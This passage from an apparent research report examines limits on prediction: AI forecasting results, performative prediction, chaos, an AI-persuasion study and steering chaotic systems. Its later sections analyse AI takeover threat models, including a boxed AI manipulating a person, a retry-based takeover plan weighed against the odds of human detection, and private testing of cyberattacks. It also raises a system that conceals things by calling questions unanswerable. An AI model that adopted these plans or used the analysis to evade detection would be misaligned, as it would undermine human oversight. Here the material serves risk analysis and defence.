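The bots showed no clear improvement until 2026, when they almost caught up with the Pros. Metaculus found that the Pros did better on 64 percent of the 99 shared questions in the spring tournament, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Individual Pros still have an edge. Pros took nine of the top ten individual places in spring and six in summer, including the top four.

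On 5 September 2026, a bot won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition open to the public, for the first time. It finished ahead of hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. However, the people who enter the cup aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, describes such results as more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests.

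ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of them, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets (where people bet on events) and similar platforms.

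The institute last collected superforecasts for the benchmark in 2024, so it had to estimate how the superforecasters would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this, and adds that the superforecasters mostly worked alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and update often. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome, but both objections are reasonable. Good Judgment also suspects that some AI systems mostly copy market prices. In one earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had seen.

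The human scores have the same problem. By August 2026, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of them clearly beat the market price they had been shown, nor did the superforecasters' median. If a person and a program both stay close to the same price, they will get similar scores even if neither knows much.

### Level with people, but how far from the ceiling?

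The 2026 results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction so far, since the best bots have roughly matched trained humans without clearly beating a team of them. But a tie doesn't show that both have reached a ceiling. The bots gained almost 19 points against the Pros between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, so Metaculus may have measured them on their way past the human level. A ceiling would become a more likely explanation if bots built on much better models stayed level with the Pros for several years.

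The summer tournament also doesn't rule out a real difference between the teams. Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935 for the gap of 0.26 points, which implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way. Small improvements are particularly hard to detect when forecasts are already close to the best possible accuracy. If every event had a 70 percent chance, it would take around 1,300 questions to tell a forecaster who always said 70 percent from one who always said 65 percent.

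Even forecasters with excellent records can share a blind spot. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress in AI year after year. Earlier in summer 2026, they gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of mathematics' famous Millennium Problems that year. These mistakes may all come from one bad assumption, so they don't count as many separate failures, but they still suggest that forecasters had room to improve on this subject.

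Narayanan and Kapoor's claim was about geopolitics, but the tournaments also include questions on topics such as car deliveries, sport and oil prices. Most questions resolve within a few months, so the results provide little evidence about forecasts years ahead. Astral Codex Ten adds that, about a year earlier, AI systems did much worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

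The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations, to study conditional and causal forecasts. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and replay it as many times as they like, which they cannot do with real politics. Replays would also let them measure directly how accurate forecasts can be. If one side wins 70 of 100 replays from the same position, its chance of winning is about 70 percent, and no forecaster who sees only that position can expect a Brier score much better than 0.21.

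### Forecasts that change the outcome

A published forecast can affect the people it is about. If a traffic app predicts a long delay on a bridge, some drivers will take another route, and the delay will be shorter than predicted. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a correct public forecast is often possible despite such reactions.

Let $R(f)$ be what happens if someone publishes the forecast $f$. A self-consistent forecast is one that comes true after people react to it:

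$$R(f) = f$$

At least one such forecast exists if the reaction is continuous, with no sudden jumps, and if forecasts and outcomes stay within the same fixed range. When the forecast is at the bottom of the range, the outcome can't be lower, and when it is at the top, the outcome can't be higher, so the two must be equal somewhere in the range. The lamp that does the opposite of its prediction fails the first condition, but crowds usually react more smoothly. One driver may suddenly switch routes when the predicted delay reaches 20 minutes, but others will switch at 19 or 21.

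The forecaster still has to find the right number. Suppose the crossing takes $45 - 0.5f$ minutes when the app predicts $f$ minutes. A forecaster who knows this can solve for the forecast that will come true, which is 30. One who doesn't could publish each day's crossing time as the next day's forecast. Starting from 20, the forecasts would then be 35, 27.5, 31.25 and so on, getting closer and closer to 30.

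If drivers react more strongly, so that the crossing takes $75 - 1.5f$ minutes, the self-consistent forecast is still 30. But a forecaster who starts with 20 and uses each day's crossing time as the next day's forecast will publish 45, then 7.5, then almost 64, and the forecasts will never settle. Here, understanding how drivers react is far more useful than collecting each day's crossing time.

Machine learning researchers call this subject performative prediction, after a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues. A bank's model might decide that a borrower is risky, for example, and the bank then charges more interest, which makes the borrower more likely to default. Perdomo's team studied what happens when people repeatedly retrain a model on data that the previous version has influenced. Let $\varepsilon$ be how strongly the data react to changes in the model. The team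 proved that retraining settles on a single stable model if the measure of error is smooth and curved enough, and

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the least curvature of the error measure and $\beta$ limits how quickly its slope can change. For squared error, the two are equal, so the reaction has to be smaller than the change in the forecast that caused it. The first bridge meets this condition because each extra minute in the forecast leads drivers to change the crossing time by only half a minute.

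A stable model makes the smallest errors on the data it produces, but a different model might do better by influencing people in a way that makes them easier to predict. More than one forecast can also be self-consistent. If a trusted forecaster says a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. If the forecaster says it will survive, they may leave their money where it is. Either forecast would be correct if published, so the forecaster couldn't choose between them by learning more about the bank, and the choice would determine whether the bank fails.

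### Does chaos protect people from manipulation?

Heninger and Johnson suggest that people could be harder to manipulate if chaos in the brain makes some of their behaviour unpredictable. Individual neurons and small networks of neurons sometimes behave chaotically, but the argument also requires that this chaos affect what people do.

An experiment on rats shows how small disturbances can spread. In 2010 Michael London, Arnd Roth and colleagues estimated that one extra electrical pulse in a neuron causes about 28 extra pulses in the neurons it connects to. They concluded that the exact timing of pulses in the part of the brain they studied is too noisy to carry much information, and that this part probably relies on the average rate of pulses instead. A brain that works this way could behave reliably even if its details are chaotic. For example, someone who speaks French today will almost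 certainly still speak it tomorrow, whatever any one neuron does.

Chaos is more likely to matter when someone is torn between two options. If a tiny disturbance can decide which one they choose, even the best forecaster may have to give each option a 50% chance. Chaos could also affect long trains of thought, where each thought leads to the next. Nobody knows how often disturbances in single neurons affect important choices, so the claim that they make people's behaviour unpredictable is plausible but unproven.

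A system may be able to influence a group of people even if it can't predict what each of them will do. Suppose that 10,000 voters are each as likely to vote for one candidate as the other, and that a message raises the first candidate's chance with each voter to 52 percent. The best possible Brier score for predicting any one of these votes barely changes, from 0.25 to 0.2496. But the candidate can expect about 200 extra votes, even if the sender doesn't know which voters the message will persuade.

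### Persuasion without exact prediction

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of influence in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The study first appeared in June 2026, and a later version includes a follow-up survey from September. It analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on political opinions, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI system or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

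The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and been paid to prepare. They moved people's opinions 8.3 points further than the control conversations did, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters. The debaters then got about eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The coaching narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

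The AI systems persuaded people without an exact model of each person's brain. They all had the same general instruction, to persuade by providing information, and they could adapt to what people wrote back. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the different groups of human persuaders. Someone who knew only the 48 percent figure could do little better than a coin toss at predicting which opponents would change sides.

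The average effect was much easier to predict. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of checkable factual claims per conversation accounted for 89 percent of the variation in average persuasiveness. Averaging hundreds of conversations hides most of the differences between people, so this doesn't mean an individual's response could be predicted that well. When the researchers limited the AI's speed and message length to roughly those of the debaters, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also changed other things, so the number of claims may not fully explain the result. False claims seemed to persuade about as well as true ones.

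In another experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence over the control group, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. Narayanan and Kapoor had also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Giving a few pence to a respected charity is a weak test of that prediction, since many donors were probably glad to give. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people may respond differently when more is at stake, and that strangers in an online survey differ from people who already know and trust each other.

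The effects also faded. Among people who answered the follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. People forget arguments and hear new ones, which is enough to explain the fading without chaos. A persuader who can talk to the same person every week may not need any one conversation to have a lasting effect, but the researchers haven't yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

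## Do limits on knowledge limit what a superintelligent system could do?

The AI persuaders in the British study changed many people's minds without being able to predict whose minds would change. A system can therefore influence events that it can't forecast in detail. But several writers on AI think that limits on prediction would constrain what a superintelligent system could do.

### From prediction to power

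Heninger and Johnson argue that planning requires predicting what each action will lead to, and that some of those predictions are impossible however intelligent the planner is. More intelligence can't improve the parts of a plan that depend on them. They conclude that chaotic systems offer "diminishing returns to intelligence". Even much more accurate measurements extend a forecast of such a system only a little.

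The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, apply the argument to organisations. They expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, design and parts of science, where others can judge a piece of work on its merits. But the head of a company or country has to choose a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until its results are known. Barak and Edelman argue that the world is so unpredictable over long periods that a sophisticated forecaster does no better than someone with a few rules of thumb. They therefore expect an AI engineer to be much more useful than an AI chief executive.

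They think this makes people less likely to lose control of AI. In their view, an AI with long-term goals of its own would have to defeat people who also have powerful AI tools. They doubt that a firm run entirely by AI would have much of an advantage over a competitor with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers.

Part of their evidence comes from cognitive tests that Swedish men took for the army.

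| Occupation | Average score (standard deviations above the mean) | Annual earnings (Swedish kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640,000 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675,000 |

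Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent of scorers. But the heads of large companies scored higher than the heads of small ones, which counts against the view that intelligence matters less when a decision involves more people.

Heninger and Johnson suggest another explanation for the scores in AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023). Companies may accept a less intelligent leader in return for other qualities, such as charisma. Heninger and Johnson also doubt that people with AI tools could compete effectively with a superintelligent system. They argue that unpredictability makes the system's advantage smaller than we might expect, but not close to zero.

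A small advantage in prediction can add up over many attempts. Suppose the best possible forecaster of a market is right 51 percent of the time, while everyone else is right 50 percent of the time. The difference hardly matters on a single bet, but over 10,000 independent bets of the same size at even odds, the better forecaster has about a 98 percent chance of making money. Even if limits on knowledge kept a superintelligent system's predictions only slightly better than everyone else's, it could therefore gain a large advantage over many predictions, though not in a contest that happens only once.

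### Does the argument prove too much?

People have eradicated smallpox and landed on the moon in the same unpredictable world that a superintelligent system would face, so chaos does not prevent planners from achieving a great deal. Nobody in 1700 could forecast the weather a month ahead, and airliners now cross the oceans every day without such forecasts.

This reply defeats only the strong version of the argument, that chaos makes intelligence useless. Heninger and Johnson don't claim that, and human achievements are compatible with diminishing returns to intelligence. But to show that a superintelligent system couldn't do much more than people, they would also need to show that people have already found most of the useful regularities in the world, which is hard to believe when people are still finding new ones. The argument would have to allow for centuries of further human progress while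 ruling out similar progress by AI.

People succeed partly by choosing plans that don't depend on what they can't predict. For example, a farmer who doesn't know which years will be dry can store enough grain to cover one bad harvest. If droughts strike at random in one year out of ten, and one good year refills the store, the farmer runs out only when two droughts come in a row, about once a century. The farmer does quite well without a forecast, though a better forecaster could get by with a smaller store.

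Planners can also make the world easier to predict. Good pinball players mostly keep the ball out of the chaotic parts of the table, and engineers put trains on rails. AI Impacts suggests that any intelligent planner would tend to reduce chaos, much as planned forests and cities are simpler than unplanned ones. A superintelligent system might therefore overcome some limits on prediction by simplifying its surroundings, which could be bad for the people living there.

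### Steering a chaotic system

A planner can also push a system towards a chosen outcome. In a chaotic system, small disturbances soon have large effects. This makes long forecasts unreliable, but it also means a small, well-chosen push can be enough to produce that outcome.

Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed how to turn chaotic motion into regular motion this way. A chaotic system typically has infinitely many repeating paths that it could follow, but they are all unstable, so it never stays on one for long. Their method keeps it on one of them:

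1. Record how the system behaves and find some of its repeating paths.
2. Choose the path that gives the best results.
3. Measure how quickly the system drifts away from that path, and how it responds to a small change in some setting.
4. Wait until the system comes close to the path by itself.
5. Adjust the setting just enough to bring the system back, and keep doing so at every step.

The freshman's fish pond is a simple example. Its population follows the equation $x_{t+1} = r x_t(1-x_t)$, where $r$ is normally 4. A pond that is exactly three-quarters full stays that way, because $4 \times 0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.75$. But any small deviation doubles every week and switches direction. Suppose the owner can change $r$ slightly by giving the fish more or less food. When the pond is close to three-quarters full,

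$$x_{t+1} - 0.75 \approx -2(x_t - 0.75) + 0.1875\,(r-4)$$

She wants the left side to be zero, so she sets

$$r = 4 + 10.7\,(x_t - 0.75)$$

If the pond is 75.2 percent full, she raises $r$ to 4.021, and a week later the pond is almost exactly 75 percent full.

If she can change $r$ by only 1 percent, this works only when the pond's population is within about 0.4 percentage points of the target. The population enters that range about once every 180 weeks. If she can change $r$ by 10 percent, she waits only about 18 weeks. Ott and colleagues found the same trade-off in a different chaotic equation, where smaller changes meant longer waits.

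The method doesn't require accurate long-range forecasts. If the owner's count is off by 0.1 percent of the pond's capacity, a forecast based on it becomes useless after about two months. But if she counts the fish every week, each new count replaces the last before the error grows much. The population then stays within about 0.2 percentage points of the target as long as she keeps counting and adjusting.

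She doesn't need the true equation either. Ott and colleagues explain how to find the repeating paths and the system's response from measurements alone, which is a great advantage for a planner whose theories might be structurally wrong.

The method has worked on real systems. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, 2006), a later encyclopedia article, lists experiments on lasers, chemical reactions and heart tissue. It also describes how NASA sent an old space probe to a comet in 1985, although it had little fuel left. The combined gravity of the Earth and the moon made the probe's path chaotic, so small engine burns could greatly change where it went.

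People can stabilise some systems without measuring them at all. A pendulum balanced upside down normally falls over at the slightest touch, but it stays up if a motor shakes its pivot up and down fast enough. For a weight on a light rod of length $l$, shaken by a distance $a$ either side of the middle, the condition is

$$a\omega > \sqrt{2gl}$$

Here $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\omega$ is $2\pi$ times the number of shakes per second. A ten-centimetre pendulum shaken by one centimetre needs about 22 shakes per second to stay upright. When the pendulum leans, the shaking pushes it back towards the vertical on average, and at that rate the push is strong enough to overcome gravity. This pendulum is unstable rather than chaotic, but shaking can also hold up a double pendulum, which normally swings chaotically.

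The mathematician John von Neumann hoped that people would one day control the unstable processes they couldn't predict, including the weather. *The Control of Dynamical Systems* is too generous in describing the early experiments as his dream come true, because the systems in them were far simpler than the weather. A weather controller would have to track billions of numbers, rather than the one that the pond's owner has to track.

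### What steering requires

AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) gives two conditions for controlling a chaotic system. The controller has to be able to make the right kind of push, and has to make it before errors have grown too large. If errors double in a time $\tau$ and the controller takes a time $d$ to measure and respond, a measurement error $e$ grows to

$$e \times 2^{d/\tau}$$

before the response takes effect. If the pond's owner received each count three weeks late, her error would grow from 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points, and changes of 1 percent in $r$ would no longer be enough.

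A fast controller can therefore manage with poor measurements. Fusion experiments confine unstable, extremely hot gas by adjusting magnets many times a second, without a long forecast of what the gas will do. But a system that can no longer measure and adjust what it is controlling loses control of it, usually within the prediction horizon. Nobody could bring a storm to a chosen city next month by making one small disturbance in the air today, because countless other gusts would also affect the storm, and somebody would have to keep measuring and correcting for them.

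The human brain would be especially hard to control exactly. AI Impacts reports that chaos in neurons typically amplifies errors in less than a second, and argues that complete control would require precise inputs inside the brain. This is good reason to doubt that a superintelligent system could control someone's every thought with a few well-chosen sentences. But the persuasion results show that shifting people's average opinion doesn't require that kind of control.

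An opponent can also counteract what a system does. If an intruder tries to empty the pond of fish, the owner can correct each small change when she next counts them. She has to act quickly and make large enough corrections, but she doesn't have to be as clever as the intruder. People could defend against a superintelligent system in a similar way if they noticed its actions early and could reverse them.

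Opponents can also choose at random, but this helps only when they have several options that are about equally good. Someone who picks rock, paper or scissors with a quantum coin will break even on average against any player, however intelligent. In chess, though, a player who moves at random will lose. A strong chess program doesn't need to predict a beginner's next move, because it can win whichever move the beginner makes.

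Intelligence also can't always make up for a lack of resources. A perfect chess player who started with only a king could never win. A superintelligent system's power would therefore depend partly on the resources people give it or let it acquire.

### Experiments and waiting

When a planner doesn't have the data to predict or steer something, the usual solution is an experiment. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, listed five things that limit how much intelligence can speed up progress. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an interactive model based on his list, gives them roughly as follows:

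- Experiments take time in the real world.
- Some problems need data that nobody has yet.
- Some systems are intrinsically complex.
- People may resist a change, or have to approve it.
- The laws of physics set hard limits.

Amodei still expected AI to speed up discoveries in biology at least tenfold.

The development of Covid-19 vaccines shows how much the time experiments take can matter. In January 2020, Moderna designed its vaccine within about two days of the virus's genetic sequence becoming public. US regulators authorised it 11 months later. In the main trial, researchers gave about 30,000 people either the vaccine or a dummy injection, then had to wait for enough of them to catch the disease. Designing the vaccine in two seconds instead of two days would have made almost no difference to when people could get it.

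Suppose that a project takes $A$ years of thinking and $W$ years of waiting for experiments. If a system thinks $s$ times as fast, the project takes

$$T = \frac{A}{s} + W$$

If a ten-year project consists of four years of thinking and six of waiting, a system that thinks a hundred times faster would finish it in 6.04 years. Even infinitely fast thinking would save only four years.

But the formula treats the waiting time as fixed, and a more intelligent system could reduce it by choosing better experiments or running many at once. Suppose engineers want to find the temperature at which an alloy fails, to within a millionth of the possible range. If they test one sample at a time and halve the range after each test, they need 20 rounds. If they test 999 samples at a time at evenly spaced temperatures, each round narrows the range a thousandfold, so they need only two rounds. If each round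 takes a month, they finish in two months instead of 20, but use 1,998 samples instead of 20.

Automated laboratories can also remove delays between experiments. If a laser experiment takes a minute and a person then takes a day to decide what to try next, a system that decides instantly could run these experiments more than a thousand times faster. If the experiment requires growing a field of wheat, the same system would save almost no time.

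A system still has to wait for at least one round of experiments to finish, no matter how many it runs at once. To find out whether a treatment at age 50 prevents dementia at 70, researchers have to wait 20 years or find an early sign that reliably predicts the disease. A superintelligent system might be very good at finding such signs, but it would need a theory of how the sign relates to the disease and evidence that the treatment affects both, so relying on the sign adds another way to be wrong.

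### Calculating instead of experimenting

A system that knows the laws of physics could skip some experiments by calculating the results. Physicists know the equation that determines how electrons behave in ordinary materials, but solving it exactly takes an enormous amount of work. To describe $N$ electrons with just ten possible positions along each of three dimensions, a computer has to store about

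$$10^{3N}$$

numbers. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. That makes $10^{84}$ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. This report's definition sets no upper limit on a superintelligent system's computing power, but nobody could build an ordinary computer with that much memory.

A quantum computer could in principle hold the same state in about 280 quantum bits, but that doesn't guarantee it could find the answer quickly.

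Physicists therefore use approximations. In one common method, computing time grows with the cube of the number of electrons, so ten times as many electrons take about a thousand times as long. The method's simplest version often underestimates a material's band gap, which determines the colour of an LED's light, by a third or more. Researchers still use such methods to choose which of thousands of possible materials to make and test.

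Even when an exact calculation is too difficult, a good approximation may be possible. Nobody can calculate the folded shape of a large protein by solving the equation for all its electrons. But in 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted many of these shapes accurately, after learning from more than 100,000 structures that experimenters had measured. A superintelligent system would probably find many more shortcuts like this, but some would depend on data that somebody first had to collect.

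### Takeover plans

Some people worry that a superintelligent system would take control of the world from humans. AI Impacts describes a story in which an AI confined to a box talks to someone and causes them to use a slightly different tone with the next person they meet. The change in tone starts a chain of events that no human could follow, which ends with tiny factories that can kill everyone.

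AI Impacts is right that no intelligence could carry out a plan that required it to predict a long chain of chaotic events without being able to see or correct any of them. But AI Impacts also says that few people's concerns depend on such a plan. A more realistic plan would let the system check its progress and try again when something went wrong.

Suppose a plan has 20 steps, each of which works 90 percent of the time. If the system gets only one attempt at each step, the plan has about a 12 percent chance of working. If it can retry failed steps as often as it likes, the plan will eventually succeed unless someone stops it. If people have a 10 percent chance of noticing each failure, and shut the system down when they do, the plan's chance of success is about 80 percent. If they have a 50 percent chance of noticing each failure, it falls to about 34 percent.

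These numbers are invented, but they show why unpredictability alone offers little protection. It causes some steps to fail, but this makes people safer only if they notice the failures and can respond. Defenders face the same limits and can't predict next month's weather any better than the system can.

The need for experiments matters more if a system's plan relies on a technology nobody has built. The system would have to get materials, run tests and deal with surprises, and each test would give people a chance to notice. Experiments are less of an obstacle for attacks on computers, because a system can often copy a program and try thousands of attacks on the copy in private. Barak and Edelman recommend more work on prevention, such as software with a mathematical proof of security, partly because it would also protect against human attackers.

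### Copying a brain

Whole-brain emulation means simulating a particular brain on a computer in enough detail to reproduce what it does. Some researchers use it to estimate the most computing power human-level AI would need. AI Impacts collects estimates ranging from $10^{11}$ to $10^{43}$ operations per second, depending mainly on whether the simulation has to include only neurons or every molecule.

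Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos could make brain emulation much harder or impossible. If a tiny event inside a neuron can change what the whole brain does, a simulation that leaves out such events won't match the original. AI Impacts says that even the most accurate possible copy would stop matching the original's chaotic activity within about a second.

This would be a serious problem for anyone using a copy to predict a person's exact words tomorrow, but it matters much less for building a mind as capable as the original. If a stray molecule had moved differently, the original brain would have taken a different path and been just as intelligent. A simulation could replace those tiny disturbances with random numbers and follow one of the many paths the brain might have taken.

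Heninger and Johnson reply that the range of likely behaviour might itself change chaotically, so a simulation couldn't draw from fixed statistics. But a simulation doesn't need those statistics in advance if it reproduces the processes that generate them. It is still an open question whether it can do that without modelling every molecule.

Missing measurements may be a bigger obstacle than chaos. Since 1986, biologists have known how the 302 neurons of a small worm, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, are connected, but AI Impacts reported in 2023 that nobody had yet made a simulation that behaves like the worm. A wiring diagram shows which neurons are connected, but not how strongly each one affects the others or how those effects change. A superintelligent system could design better ways to measure these effects, but it couldn't work out a particular animal's memories from a wiring diagram alone.

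The difficulty of emulating a brain is also weak evidence about whether human-level AI is possible. Developers have built capable AI systems without copying a brain, just as engineers built aircraft without copying a bird's muscles and feathers.

### Taking a system's word for it

Limits on knowledge matter most when people can't check a superintelligent system's answers. Often they won't need to trust the system, because checking a solution is generally easier than finding it, as Barak and Edelman point out. Mathematicians can check a proof they could never have found, and engineers can test a bridge design before anyone builds it.

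A long-term strategy is harder to check. Barak and Edelman compare an AI adviser, which explains how a decision would improve something people can measure, with an AI chief executive whose strategy succeeds only if people follow it for years. They liken that strategy to sacrificing a queen in chess for reasons that can't be explained without going through an enormous number of possible moves. People would have to follow the strategy blindly, and after an early loss they couldn't tell whether it was working or was a bad strategy.

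Sometimes the system's evidence doesn't settle which theory is true. Suppose two theories, $A$ and $B$, predict everything the system has observed equally well, but the system is 99 percent sure of $A$ because it is simpler. As with the brain in a vat, the data favour neither theory, and the confidence comes entirely from the system's starting odds. People who hear only the 99 percent might think that the data strongly favour $A$, so they could ask the system to report separately how much of its confidence comes from the data and how much from those odds. It could still be sensible to adopt the system's odds if its preference for simple theories had led to good predictions elsewhere, but people should know that they are relying on those odds.

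A system's good record on some questions may tell us little about its reliability on others. If it has been right about 950 of 1,000 medical diagnoses, for example, we still know little about how well it can forecast how a new form of government would work in a century. Agreement between several systems is also weak evidence that they are right if they learned from similar data.

Developers could test whether a system recognises when it lacks the evidence to answer a question. They would ask it questions to which they know the answers, but withhold the facts that would settle them. If the remaining evidence leaves two answers equally likely, the system should give each a 50 percent chance, which earns a Brier score of 0.25. A system that says 99 percent will get a worse score, about 0.49 on average, so its overconfidence will soon be obvious. The test works best if the withheld facts resemble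 those missing from the questions people care about.

Even when a system can't answer a question, it may be able to suggest how to find out. If one of a town's two wells is contaminated, and the town's records give each well the same chance of being the contaminated one, the town should test the water rather than choose a well on the system's advice.

People should also be careful if a system says that nobody could know the answer to a question, because it might be mistaken or be hiding something. They could ask it to explain what makes the question unanswerable, such as how fast errors grow or why two rival theories predict the same observations. They may be able to check that explanation even if they can't answer the question.
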